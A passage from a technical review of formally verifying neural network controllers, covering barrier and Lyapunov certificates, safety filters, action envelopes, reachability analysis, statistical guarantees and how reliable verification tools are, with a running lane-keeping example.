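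When the inequality does not hold with the required margin at a grid point, the checker tests whether it holds without the margin. If it still fails, the candidate is wrong at that point, and the checker returns the point to the learner. If it holds, the cell may be too large, so the checker splits it.

Badings and colleagues tested this on policies and certificates with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each, running every task ten times with a 30-minute limit. On four tasks with two-dimensional states, they verified ρ = 0.999999 in 42 to 175 seconds on average. A baseline without their two improvements failed on one of these tasks at every probability tried, and on the pendulum it succeeded only for ρ = 0.8, taking 12 minutes. On one task with three-dimensional states, the new method verified ρ = 0.999999 in about eight minutes, but on the other the highest probability it verified was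 0.9999. On a task with four-dimensional states, it verified 0.9999 within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

The paper states its problem as verifying a given policy, but in these runs the learner retrained the policy along with the certificate, and the initial training for the main experiments had already penalised steepness. The results therefore show how quickly the method finds a policy it can certify, which is easier than certifying a fixed policy.

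### Bounding whole boxes at once

Bound propagation avoids the gaps between grid points by checking the inequality over a whole box of states. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to do this with the neural network verifier α,β-CROWN. The engineer combines the policy, dynamics model and certificate into one computation graph, a chart of the elementary operations that lead from the state to the quantity that has to be positive. For each operation, the program finds linear functions that bound the output from below and above throughout the box, then combines them into linear bounds on the final quantity. If the lower bound is positive, the inequality holds throughout the box. If not, the program splits the box and tries again, because linear bounds are tighter on smaller boxes.

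In the lane example with u = −0.7x, the quantity to bound is the margin, 0.5·B(x) − B(0.5x). When the whole lane is treated as one box, both ReLU units of the certificate change slope inside it, and the standard linear bounds give a lower bound of −0.1, which is inconclusive. After a split at the centre, each unit is linear on each half and the bound is exactly 0.4. Two boxes are enough where the grid needed seven points, because linear bounds take into account that the values before and after the step depend on the same x.

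According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, whereas SMT solvers and similar exact methods make little use of such hardware. The same program can check Lyapunov functions or barrier certificates with a few lines of code changed. However, Badings and colleagues note that neither splitting boxes nor refining grids scales well as the number of state variables grows.

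What the check proves also depends on the exact inequality the engineer enters. The tutorial's Lyapunov example includes a tolerance of one millionth because the function's value can't decrease further at the resting state. With this tolerance, the check can show that the value becomes tiny, but not that it reaches zero.

### Following the boundary region by region

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each. *Efficient Verification and Falsification* uses this to check barrier certificates in continuous time, where the motion only has to avoid crossing the certificate's zero level in the unsafe direction. The algorithm picks two states where the certificate has opposite signs and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds a region that contains part of the zero level. It then moves across shared faces to neighbouring regions until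 it has visited every region the zero level passes through. The certificate's slope is constant in each region, so the last step is to check whether the system's velocity ever points in the unsafe direction relative to that slope.

This condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so a genuine violation proves that the candidate is not a valid certificate. Of 24 candidates for systems with two to six dimensions, the method verified 17 and refuted 7. An earlier exact method verified only 5 and reached no conclusion on the rest.

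Running time rose steeply with the size of the certificate network. A certificate with 32 neurons took 4 seconds in two dimensions. In six dimensions, two layers of eight neurons took just under six minutes, but two layers of twelve took more than eight and a half hours, about 90 times as long. The method also takes the closed loop as a single given equation, so if that equation contained a neural policy, the solver would have to handle the policy in every region.

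### Docking a spacecraft

The study by Mandal and colleagues shows how much the certificate's design can matter. Their task resembles the chaser satellite's, but the spacecraft moves in a plane, so its state has only four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. It must reach a square 70 centimetres wide around the target while obeying a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, readily produced policies that docked but not ones that were reliably safe. A policy with two layers of 32 neurons docked in all of its 4,000 simulated runs but obeyed the speed limit in only 5 per cent of them.

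The researchers trained a policy and a certificate jointly and checked them with Marabou, a solver for neural networks. They made five attempts for each square of starting positions and allowed 12 hours per attempt. The certificate's value had to fall by at least 10⁻⁷ at each step until the spacecraft docked, a margin small enough that rounding errors could matter.

Only one of 25 attempts with a plain certificate network succeeded, on the smallest starting square. The researchers then set the certificate's value by a simple rule inside the docking area and the unsafe set, and used the network everywhere else. With this rule, the separation condition holds automatically, and any step into the docking area counts as progress. This change was enough for starting squares up to 6 metres wide.

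To cover larger starting squares, they built chains of policies and certificates. They first certified a policy for a small square. They then trained another policy and certificate for a larger square, with the easier goal of reaching any state that the previous certificate covered, and repeated this for larger and larger squares.

| Width of starting square | Policies in the chain | Total time, fastest to slowest | Successful attempts |
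|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1 | 1.2–2.3 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 6 m | 1 | 1.0–2.7 hours | 2 of 5 |
| 6 m | 2 | 2.4–2.9 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 14 m | 3 | 2.5–3.0 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 22 m | 5 | 5.7–9.1 hours | 5 of 5 |

The times for the chains include only the fastest attempt at each earlier stage, so they understate the total computation. The chains also complicate the deployed controller. The spacecraft switches to the next policy when it enters the region that the next certificate covers, so it has to evaluate that certificate in flight. The operator therefore can no longer delete the certificates once the checker has accepted them.

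### Thousands of dimensions, under an assumption

The systems discussed so far had at most six state variables. Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000, where the competing methods either failed to converge or ran out of memory. They did this by considering only monotone systems, in which raising any state variable never lowers any of them at the next step. Traffic is a natural example, since adding cars to one road now does not reduce the number of cars on any road later.

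They also assume that the unsafe set is upper-closed, meaning that if a state is unsafe, so is every state with equal or higher values. For such systems, they prove that safety holds if and only if a monotone certificate exists, so the learner can use a network architecture that only produces monotone functions.

This means that checking a box of states takes at most one simulated step. Let p be the box's lowest corner and q its highest. No state in the box has a lower certificate value than p, and none leads to a higher value after one step than q does. If the value at p is above the safe level, the condition doesn't apply anywhere in the box. Otherwise, the checker simulates one step from q and confirms that the certificate value there is at or below the safe level. The check doesn't require a Lipschitz constant or even the system's equations. Under mild assumptions about how the boxes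 divide the space, the number of simulator queries grows in proportion to the number of state variables.

But the engineer has to know that the closed loop is monotone, and a neural policy can easily break monotonicity. In the lane example, u = −0.7x gives the monotone loop 0.5x, but u = −2.2x gives −x, which reverses the order of any two positions. The lane's unsafe set isn't upper-closed either, since −1 is unsafe and 0 is not. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, and that controllers can often enforce monotonicity. The results for thousands of dimensions still depend on this structure, so they don't imply that an arbitrary neural policy of that size could be certified.

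### Certifying during training or afterwards

A failed search for a certificate does not show whether a finished policy is safe, so it may help to bring the certificate into the policy's training. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested this in *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning*. Their checker proves that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares, and it returns the margin by which the certificate's condition holds. They trained one group of controllers directly on that margin and another on violations at sampled grid points. A third group had no certificate until training had finished.

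On a single pendulum, both groups that used the certificate in training passed every time, while only one in five of the controllers certified after training did. On chains of two and three pendulums, every controller passed. On two pendulums, certifying after training left smaller margins than training on the margin itself (0.0019 against 0.0036). With five runs for one and two pendulums and only a short trial for three, the experiment shows that certifying after training can give worse results, but not that it usually does. It also doesn't explain why the failures occurred only on the smallest system.

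A second experiment gave a clearer result. A network had to propose designs whose certified score beat a reference value by a fixed amount. Training on the certified score produced no violations in 160 designs, training on samples produced 30, and training without the certificate produced 160. The last figure is unsurprising because that training did not include the requirement. The comparison with sampling is more informative, although the sampling failures were concentrated in a few training runs.

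In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) point out that when training on counterexamples, as in the usual loop, it is not obvious which states to add or how many. The alternative is certified training, which computes the loss from bounds over whole boxes of states. Li and colleagues note that the bounds in α,β-CROWN are differentiable, so training can improve the bounds themselves instead of correcting one state at a time.

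Taken to its limit, this approach removes the separate check. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) defines a loss over sets that together cover all the starting states, all the unsafe states and the certificate's entire zero level. The zero level moves as the weights change, so the program covers it by repeatedly splitting the state space and discarding pieces that provably contain no zero. A loss of zero then proves that the certificate is valid, provided that the part of the training program that computes the loss is sound. In the usual loop, only the checker has to be sound.

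### Verification without a certificate

Reachability analysis can also prove a policy safe, without a certificate function B. It starts with the set of possible starting states, computes a set that is sure to contain every next state, and repeats. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the policy is safe for that many steps. For the vehicle with u = −0.7x, the starting interval from −0.5 to 0.5 shrinks to ±0.25, then to ±0.125, so the policy is clearly safe.

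For a neural policy, the computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can build up over many steps. Chaudhury and colleagues trained a linear policy that steered a wheeled robot past two obstacles in every sampled run, but the computed sets overlapped an obstacle, so the fast method could not prove the policy safe. A neural policy trained to keep the sets small passed the check over 24 steps. In another test, two policies drove the robot almost identically, yet the computed sets were much tighter for the one whose training had penalised loose bounds more heavily. A policy can therefore be hard to verify for reasons that hardly show in its behaviour. The method also worked on a six-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone for 20 steps of 0.4 seconds, or 8 seconds of flight.

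To go beyond a fixed number of steps, Chaudhury and colleagues looked for a set that the system never leaves. In one robot experiment, the set computed for step 23 lay inside the set for step 22, so a robot that enters the step 22 set stays there forever. If none of the sets up to step 22 touches the unsafe region, reachability analysis has produced a barrier certificate, which equals −1 on those sets and 1 everywhere else.

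Unrolling is another way to do without a certificate. The engineer gives the solver one copy of the policy for each time step and has it check the whole run at once. Mandal and colleagues judged this hopeless for the spacecraft, which needed at least 50 steps on average to dock.

Reachability analysis can also run backwards, from a set of outcomes to all the inputs that lead there. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) does this for large networks with a special kind of polynomial activation function. One of its cases is a controller for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The guarantee, however, covers a substitute network that represents a linearised version of the closed loop, and only experiments connect that network to the original controller. The method scales here partly because it verifies a simpler system than the original controller.

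### What the separation saves

The advantage of a separate certificate over these alternatives is that checking a single step can prove safety for unlimited time. For the spacecraft, the one-step condition contains one copy of the policy no matter how long docking takes, whereas unrolling would need 50 or more copies.

The engineer can also give the certificate whatever form is easiest to check, because it doesn't control the machine. Badings and colleagues could replace it with its logarithm, and Mandal and colleagues could overwrite its values on whole regions, without affecting the machine's actions, whereas similar changes to a policy would alter them.

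In principle, the separation also lets the engineer leave a tested policy unchanged. The evidence for this is weaker, because the strongest results for neural policies here, on high probabilities and on docking, came from methods that retrained the policy until it passed.

The checker still has to analyze the policy when the certificate is a separate network. L_π is a factor in the amount of computation every grid requires, the policy's ReLU units add to the combinations that a solver must rule out, and bound propagation has to pass through the policy to reach the next state. Verifying a large policy therefore takes a lot of computation even with a small certificate, and the largest policies in the experiments with both networks had only three hidden layers of 128 neurons.

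## When the certificate also chooses the action

An engineer can avoid analysing a large policy by proving the weaker claim that at every safe state, *some* allowed action satisfies the one-step condition. A certificate with this property is a control barrier function. It does not show that any particular policy is safe, so something else has to ensure that the machine takes one of the safe actions. Often an onboard program does this by evaluating the certificate at every step and overriding the policy when necessary.

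### Some action or this action

For a policy π, the safety proof with a barrier certificate B needs only

B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

*Control Closure Certificates* replaces the policy's action with an unspecified one:

for every x with B(x) ≤ 0, there is an allowed u with B(f(x, u)) ≤ 0.

The vehicle's next offset is 1.2x + u, and B(x) = |x| − 0.8. At x = 0.8, any u between −1.76 and −0.16 keeps the next offset within 0.8, so the second condition holds there. The policy u = 0 falls outside this range and violates the first condition. *Control Closure Certificates* therefore proves only that a safe controller exists.

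Control theorists have a name for each property. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of states as forward invariant if a given closed loop never leaves it, and control invariant if some controller could keep the machine inside it. The names of certificates don't reliably show which property is meant. For example, *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) uses "control barrier function" for a certificate that belongs to one given policy. To know what a certificate proves, a reader has to check whether its inequality contains the policy's action or a free choice of action.

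### Weak actuators shrink the safe set

Suppose the vehicle can only steer with |u| ≤ 0.1. From 0.8, it then moves to at least 0.86 in one step however it steers, so |x| − 0.8 is no longer a control barrier function. Each step increases the offset by a fifth, and a correction of 0.1 can cancel that increase only up to |x| = 0.5. The function |x| − 0.5 is still valid and only just covers the starting states. A vehicle at 0.51 reaches the edge of the lane 22 steps later even if it steers back as hard as it can.

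Limits on the available actions make control barrier functions hard to find. Singletary and colleagues note that control invariant sets can be constructed systematically when actions have no limits, but that real limits make the problem difficult. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise identifies finding a valid function under bounded actions, rather than using one, as the main challenge. One way to prove that a safe action exists is to give a rule for choosing one. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) pairs its certificate with such a rule, which must respect the actuator limits throughout the certified set.

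*Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2024) checks the condition without such a rule. It works in continuous time, where the condition depends on B's rate of change, which is B's slope multiplied by the machine's velocity. The checker must therefore bound both the value and the slope of the certificate network over each box of states. In the systems studied, the velocity depends linearly on the action, so the best action always lies at a corner of the allowed set. The checker bounds the value, slope and velocity separately and combines the worst cases, so it can reject a valid function but never accepts an invalid one. Once it accepts a function, any policy is safe if it always chooses from the permitted actions and doesn't change too abruptly with the state.

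### The smallest safe change

A safety filter makes the policy choose from the permitted actions. The policy proposes an action, and the standard filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − proposed u|² over the allowed u that satisfy the one-step condition.

If the proposal satisfies the condition, the filter returns it unchanged. At x = 0.8, if the proposal is u = 0, the filter returns −0.16, the nearest permitted action. In continuous time, the condition is usually linear in the action, so finding the nearest permitted action is a quadratic program, which solvers handle quickly.

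The constant λ in the one-step condition determines how early the filter intervenes. Suppose the vehicle starts at 0.5 with a policy that never steers. If the filter requires only that B stay at or below zero, it does nothing until the vehicle reaches 0.72, then corrects by −0.064 and by −0.16 at every later step. If it requires the next value of B to be at most half the current one (λ = 0.5), it begins correcting at 0.6, first by −0.02 and then by gradually larger amounts.

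In both cases the vehicle ends up at or near 0.8 and stays there. This is safe but poor driving, because the filter only prevents violations and the policy does not steer back to the centre. Dawson and colleagues describe a version that adds a Lyapunov condition to move the machine towards a goal and relaxes that condition when it conflicts with safety. Even this version can deadlock when no safe direction leads closer to the goal.

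Some filters avoid the optimisation by keeping a backup controller ready. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, first verify a certificate network for a simple backup policy. At run time, the filter predicts the state that would follow the main policy's action. If the certificate is zero or less at that state, the filter allows the action; otherwise, the backup acts. With u = −0.7x as the backup for the lane, the filter would replace u = 0 at x = 0.8 with −0.56, a much larger change than −0.16, but it would not have to search for the new action. This method is closely related to the Simplex design and depends on a certificate for one particular policy, the backup.

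They tested the filter on a simulated model racing car with a steering delay of 0.11 seconds and randomly placed obstacles. The main controller collided in all five runs, the backup in four, and the filtered controller in none. The filter intervened about 58 per cent of the time on average. The proof assumes that the learned model of the car under the backup policy is exact within the certified set, and that the free space on either side of the car stays constant, although obstacles change it. The collision-free runs are therefore experimental evidence for the design, not a result guaranteed by the proof.

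### A filter on a fighter jet

Singletary and colleagues flew a filter on a modified F-16 in September 2024, with a human pilot in the place of the policy. Their backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. The filter simulates this turn from the current state and calculates how close the aircraft would come to its limits. It then blends the two commands:

action = (1 − w) × pilot's command + w × backup command.

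The weight w is 1 at the edge of the safe set and falls towards zero further inside, so the pilot keeps partial control until the edge. This design needs neither an optimisation nor the certificate's slope, which would have taken a lot of computation for an aircraft model with eight state variables.

The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the researchers count all 14 tests as successes. In the g-force test, the filter only limited the command to between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured force still went past the limits by fractions of a g, which the researchers attribute to the lag between a command and the aircraft's response. Their model includes a lag but predicts no overshoot.

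### The certificate as a working part

A filter's certificate is part of the deployed controller, unlike a certificate used only before deployment. If the copy on the vehicle gave values 0.2 too low, the filter would allow an offset of 1, which is unsafe. Delays can be almost as bad. If each correction arrives one step late, and the vehicle is at 0.8 with no correction pending, it drifts to 0.96 and then to 0.992, less than a centimetre from the unsafe region, before a large enough correction takes effect.

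The solver may also find that no allowed action satisfies the condition. With |u| ≤ 0.1 at x = 0.8, a strict solver would return no action. Practical filters therefore include slack, a variable that lets the solver violate the condition at a penalty. The solver would then return u = −0.1 with a slack of 0.06, and the vehicle would move to 0.86. That action is the best available, but the safety theorem no longer applies.

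Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, show that when such a filter uses a model learned from data, a machine that satisfies the constraint still satisfies it after one step if the slack is zero and the model's error is within a chosen margin. They set the margin to cover about 95 per cent of the model's errors on data collected by one policy. When other trained policies flew simulated quadrotors, the margin covered as few as 3 per cent of the errors.

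The cause was the training data, in which the collecting policy had varied its actions so little that only about 3 per cent of the variation was independent of the state. The fit therefore could not separate the effect of the motors from the effect of the state, and in the learned model of one quadrotor, one of the four motors pushed in the wrong direction. Collecting data with much larger random variations in the actions raised coverage to between 88 and 96 per cent on the quadrotor tasks. Recalibrating the margin on a new policy's flights also restored coverage, but made the margins 5 to 13 times as large, which leaves the actuators less room to satisfy the condition.

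These results qualify the idea that one filter can protect any policy. The filter's formula does not contain the policy, but a new policy may propose actions for which the model is wrong. Kushwaha and Biron also test the policy and filter together. They freeze both, run fresh episodes and use a statistical test to bound the probability of an unsafe episode, without assuming that the model is right. The bound applies only to that policy with that filter. Of 120 policies trained without a filter, 78 passed on their own and 114 passed with a filter added.

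### Proving that a policy stays inside an envelope

The permitted actions can also serve as a specification for the policy. In the lane, every action that satisfies

−0.8 − 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 0.8 − 1.2x

keeps the next offset within 0.8. These limits form an action envelope. If a checker proves that a policy's output lies between them whenever |x| ≤ 0.8, the policy is safe for unlimited time and doesn't need a filter. The policies u = −0.7x, −1.7x and −2.2x all pass, with the same envelope and the same argument about the vehicle. The policy u = 0 fails wherever |x| is more than two thirds.

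Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) developed this approach, called VerSAILLE, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. It has three steps.

1. An engineer describes the machine and a set of permitted actions in a logic that can handle differential equations, and proves with a theorem prover that any sequence of permitted actions is safe. The proof includes an invariant, a condition on the state that permitted actions preserve.
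2. A program derives from this proof a formula that is true of a state and an action only if the envelope permits that action in that state.
3. A neural network checker searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network's action violates the formula. If it proves that there is none, the safety proof for the envelope carries over to the network.

In their cruise-control example, a car approaches another moving at constant speed. The invariant ensures that full braking can still prevent a crash, so the gap must be at least v²/(2b) when the car closes at speed v and can brake at rate b. The car may always brake fully, and it may brake more gently or accelerate when the gap is large enough. A network can therefore learn to drive comfortably or save energy within these limits.

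The network checker doesn't have to handle the car's motion, because the first proof already covers it. In the paper's first version, Teuber and colleagues note that they analyse the physical system once and reuse the formulas whenever they retrain the network. One network with four layers of 64 units chose an unsafe action on about 3 per cent of its inputs. After they had twice retrained it on the failing cases and rechecked it, the only remaining failures were at gaps below 0.08 on a scale that runs to 100. The original checks of this network and a smaller one took between 53 and 144 seconds.

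They also used an existing safety proof for aircraft collision avoidance to check networks of 270 ReLU units each, which other researchers had built to advise pilots. For an intruding aircraft in level flight, the networks were safe after two of the eight possible previous advisories and unsafe after the other six. In one failure, the pilot is following an advisory to climb when the network switches the advisory to descend, and six seconds later the two aircraft nearly collide.

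The approach depends on having a good envelope. Cruise control and collision avoidance have well-understood ones, but a new robot may not. An envelope can also be too strict. For example, a vehicle that swings out to 0.9 and always returns is safe, but the envelope above rejects its policy.

### Building the controller around its proof

The structure of a controller can itself make a proof easier. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, write the network as an equation for its hidden values η, given a measurement y:

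η = φ(Wη + Uy + b).

Here φ is the activation function and W, U and b are trained. The action is a linear combination of y and η, plus a constant. Ordinary layered networks are a special case, but the hidden units may also feed back into one another. A simple limit on W guarantees that the equation has exactly one solution, and the training procedure enforces this limit after every update.

If the machine's dynamics are linear, the activation function is the only nonlinear part of the closed loop, and the proof can rely on bounds on its output instead of its exact form. Let the vehicle steer by u = −0.7x − 0.5η, where η is the output of a ReLU unit given x. The next offset is 0.5x − 0.5η. A ReLU's output always lies between zero and its input, so the next offset lies between zero and 0.5x. The function x² shrinks to a quarter or less at every step, whether or not the unit is active. For larger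 networks, a matrix inequality applies the same reasoning to all the units at once and can be solved efficiently. The checker doesn't have to go through each combination of active and inactive units, but it may reject a good controller because the proof has to work for every activation function within the same bounds.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui train the controller in simulation, then fix its weights and look for a quadratic Lyapunov function that satisfies the inequality. They accept the controller only if they find one. The Lyapunov function never runs on the machine. The basic inequality proves stability from every state, which an unstable machine with weak actuators, such as the vehicle lost at 0.51, cannot have. Such machines need a separate check over a limited region.

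A controller with this restricted structure can still perform well. For a system with next state 1.5x + u, |u| ≤ 1 and a start anywhere between −1 and 1, a controller with two ReLU units has an expected total squared offset of about 0.361, while no linear controller can get below 0.417. A linear controller must stay within the limit at the largest offset, so it steers too gently near the centre. The neural controller steers more sharply there and holds the maximum correction further out. Calafiore and El Ghaoui proved this result by direct calculation for one small system, and they note that their controllers cannot beat the best nonlinear controller.

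### What each design costs

| Design | What runs on the machine | What to recheck when the policy changes | What performance it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop certificate | The policy | The one-step condition, for the new policy | Nothing at run time, though training may alter the policy so that it passes |
| Safety filter | The policy, the certificate, the model, and a solver or backup | Whether the model is accurate for the new policy's actions | Whatever the corrections cost |
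| Action envelope | The policy | That the new policy's actions stay inside | Safe behaviour outside the envelope |
| Controller built for a proof | The controller | The matrix inequality, for the new weights | Controllers and machines that the inequality can't handle |

Filters are most useful when nobody can analyse the policy. A pilot has no weights to check, and a policy that is still learning changes too often for anyone to certify each version. There is also a theoretical argument that filtering need not reduce performance in the long run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the machine out of the largest set of states where it can be kept safe for ever. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every other policy safe. The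 best policy behind the filter therefore performs as well as the best safe policy.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that training starts inside the safe set. The lane filter based on |x| − 0.8 is not perfect if steering is strong, because it forbids offsets between 0.8 and 1 from which the vehicle could still return. The theorem also guarantees convergence only for learning algorithms that would converge without the filter. Oh and colleagues report no violations during training on simulated tasks, with final performance at least as good as without the filter. But Kushwaha and Biron found that 4 of 10 training runs stalled because their filter turned many different proposals into the same action, so the learner could not distinguish better proposals from worse ones. Penalizing proposals that needed correction solved the problem. On simulated walking and running tasks,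 their filter still allowed speed-limit violations on up to 2.4 per cent of steps, and a margin large enough for certification eliminated most of the reward.

An offline proof avoids these difficulties because the policy that engineers tested is the one that acts. It also requires less of the model, which has to be right only about the action the policy takes in each state, while a filter's model has to be right about any action a policy might propose. If the proof fails, it fails before deployment, when there is still time to retrain. With a filter, it may become clear that no safe action exists only when the machine is already in danger.

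A system can combine the two approaches. For the few states where the cruise-control network still failed, Teuber and colleagues suggest an emergency-braking backup. The offline proof covers almost all the driving, and the backup only has to act when the gap to the car ahead is very small.

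## Which parts must be trusted

A machine can crash even though its certificate passed the check if the checker has a bug or the theorem that links the inequalities to safety is wrong. It can also crash if the dynamics model or the specification doesn't fit the real machine, or if the machine runs a different policy from the one that engineers checked. Faults in the training data, the learner, the policy or the certificate network can't cause such a crash by themselves, because a sound checker rejects any policy and certificate that together break the inequalities.

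| Part | What follows if it is wrong or hostile | Must it be trusted for the safety claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Training gives a poor policy or certificate, which may fail the check | No, unless the dynamics model comes from the data |
| Learner | The same, or training never finishes | No |
| Policy | The check fails, or the policy is safe but may drive badly | No |
| Certificate network | The check fails, even if the policy is safe | No |
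| Checker | It may accept an unsafe policy | Yes |
| Proof rule | The inequalities hold but do not imply safety | Yes |
| Dynamics model | The proof is about a different machine | Yes |
| Specification | The proof establishes the wrong property | Yes |
| Link between the checked file and the running one | The proof is about a policy that is not in control | Yes |

The table describes a certificate that engineers check before deployment and then leave off the machine. A safety filter evaluates its certificate while the machine runs, so the running copy must be trusted too.

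### Networks from an adversary

The safety theorem has no premise about where the policy and certificate networks came from. If the inequalities hold everywhere, the policy is safe, even when an adversary trained both networks.

The adversary can still supply networks that take a long time to check, or a policy that meets the specification but drives badly. For example, under the policy u = −2.2x, the vehicle never settles.

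Engineers must trust the training data if they also use it to fit the dynamics model. A fitted model can be wrong, as in Kushwaha and Biron's learned quadrotor model, where one motor pushed the wrong way. In the method of Kranzlmüller and colleagues, engineers must also trust part of the learner, because a training loss of zero is itself the proof.

The argument also requires a checker that stays sound on networks designed to fool it. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides 206 test cases in which a network was trained to violate a property at inputs that the usual search methods fail to find. These cases exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. An adversary who knew of such a bug could design a policy and certificate to exploit it.

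### Separate networks with the same blind spot

A policy and a separate certificate network can both be wrong in the same states if they are trained on the same data. Suppose all the training data for the lane come from states to the right of the centre. The policy learns u = −0.7x there, but it never learns to steer on the left, where it outputs zero. The certificate |x| − 0.8 then has zero loss at every sample. A vehicle that starts at −0.5 drifts out of the lane in four steps, yet the certificate's value there is −0.3, which indicates safety and is the same as its value at 0.5. Training the certificate later, in a separate run, would not help if it used the same data.

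A checker that covers the whole lane finds the fault, for example at −0.8, where the next offset is −0.96. It would find the fault even if a single program had trained both networks. The mathematician Jun Liu describes this arrangement in the University of Waterloo's *Who watches the AI watchman?*, where neural networks learn the safety proofs and sometimes the controllers, and a separate logic-based system verifies the proofs.

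Checking the certificate protects against biases that the policy and certificate networks share, but not against errors that the checker shares with them. If the learner and the checker both use a dynamics model that understates the drift, the checker can accept a policy that lets the real vehicle leave the lane. Only measurements of the real vehicle can expose that error. An unverified certificate doesn't protect even against the networks' shared biases, because no one has tested it outside its training data.

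### Three grades of evidence

The weakest evidence for a certificate is a low training loss, which permits no conclusion about states outside the samples.

A statistical guarantee is stronger, and in its simplest form it needs no certificate. If a trajectory from a random starting state is unsafe with probability greater than ε, the probability that N independent trajectories are all safe is less than (1 − ε)^N. For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.0115, this bound is about one in 100,000. After 1,000 safe runs, an engineer can therefore state with 99.999 per cent confidence that at most 1.15 per cent of trajectories are unsafe.

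This formula does not apply to a certificate that a learner has fitted to the same 1,000 trajectories. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) solve this problem in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* by tracking which trajectories the certificate depends on. If their algorithm would have returned the same certificate from only ten trajectories, the other 990 serve much like fresh test data. The fewer trajectories the certificate depends on, the lower the bound on the probability that a new trajectory will violate its conditions.

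Rickard and colleagues tried this on a two-dimensional system over 100 time steps, with 1,000 trajectories and 99.999 per cent confidence. The bound for a safety certificate averaged 4.4 per cent, and no violations occurred in further simulations. The direct test gave a tighter bound, 1.1 per cent, and took six seconds, compared with about two hours for the certificate. The direct test is better for anyone who only wants to know how often the system is unsafe. Rickard and colleagues value the certificate itself as a step towards designing controllers.

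They then enlarged the unsafe set until about 1.3 per cent of trajectories entered it. The method still returned a certificate, with a bound of 38.7 per cent. A certificate of this grade can therefore exist for a system known to be unsafe, so its bound matters more than its existence.

The statistical guarantee also changes what engineers have to trust. They don't need a dynamics model, which helps when no good one exists, but they do have to trust the training data and the algorithm, because the bound assumes that the training trajectories are independent and come from the same distribution as the machine's trajectories in use. The bound doesn't cover a starting state that an adversary picks, or a run longer than those in the data.

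Some methods use samples to conclude that a system is *always* safe, with a stated confidence. They require knowledge of how fast the functions involved can change, and far more data than methods that only bound the risk. For a model of an electric motor, an older method of this kind used 257,149 samples to reach 99 per cent confidence. Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 samples to bound the risk at 1 per cent with the same confidence. On a system with four state variables, the older method reached practically no confidence even with 10¹⁹ samples.

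The strongest evidence is a sound check over all the required states. It shows that every trajectory from every starting state meets the specification for unlimited time, including trajectories that would almost never appear in a random sample. For a random system, it instead bounds the probability of failure from every starting state. The result applies only to the dynamics model, so a team with a doubtful model and plenty of flight data may learn more from statistical evidence.

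### How often checkers are wrong

The main evidence on the reliability of checkers comes from an annual contest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eight of 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. Agate, which its author describes as a work in progress, had the most such answers, with 955. NeuralSAT had 94, and α,β-CROWN, which solved the most instances (3,164), had one.

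These counts measure unsoundness only indirectly. They include missing counterexamples, which are a much smaller problem than false claims of safety. They may also miss false claims of safety, because the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers look for a valid counterexample, so they catch a false "safe" only if another tool finds one. Some benchmarks are designed to avoid this problem. In one, the networks encode logic puzzles whose answers the designers already know.

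Another benchmark, cersyve, consists of neural safety certificates for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Its designers had to merge each certificate with the policy and the dynamics model into a single network so that the verification tools could read it. This conversion must also be trusted, since a mistake in it would make the checker test the wrong inequality.

### Checkers that output proofs

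When a checker finds a violation, anyone can confirm it by running the networks on that state, but a report of no violation gives the user nothing to confirm. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) modified Marabou to output a proof for that case, which a much simpler program, the proof checker, can examine.

The proof is a tree in which each branching point splits the problem according to whether one ReLU unit is active. Once enough units are fixed, the remaining constraints are linear, and each leaf (an end point of the tree) lists multipliers that show these constraints contradict one another. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints are contradictory.

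The lane needs only two leaves. Take u = −0.7x and λ = 0.5, and let n be the certificate's value after one step and m the most that the one-step condition allows. A violation would be a state where n > m. On the right half of the lane,

n = 0.5x − 0.8 and m = 0.5x − 0.4.

The leaf lists the multipliers 1 and −1. Multiplying the equations by these and adding the results gives n − m = −0.4, which contradicts n > m. The left half works the same way with −0.5x in place of 0.5x. The proof checker only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that the two halves cover the lane, so it never has to search.

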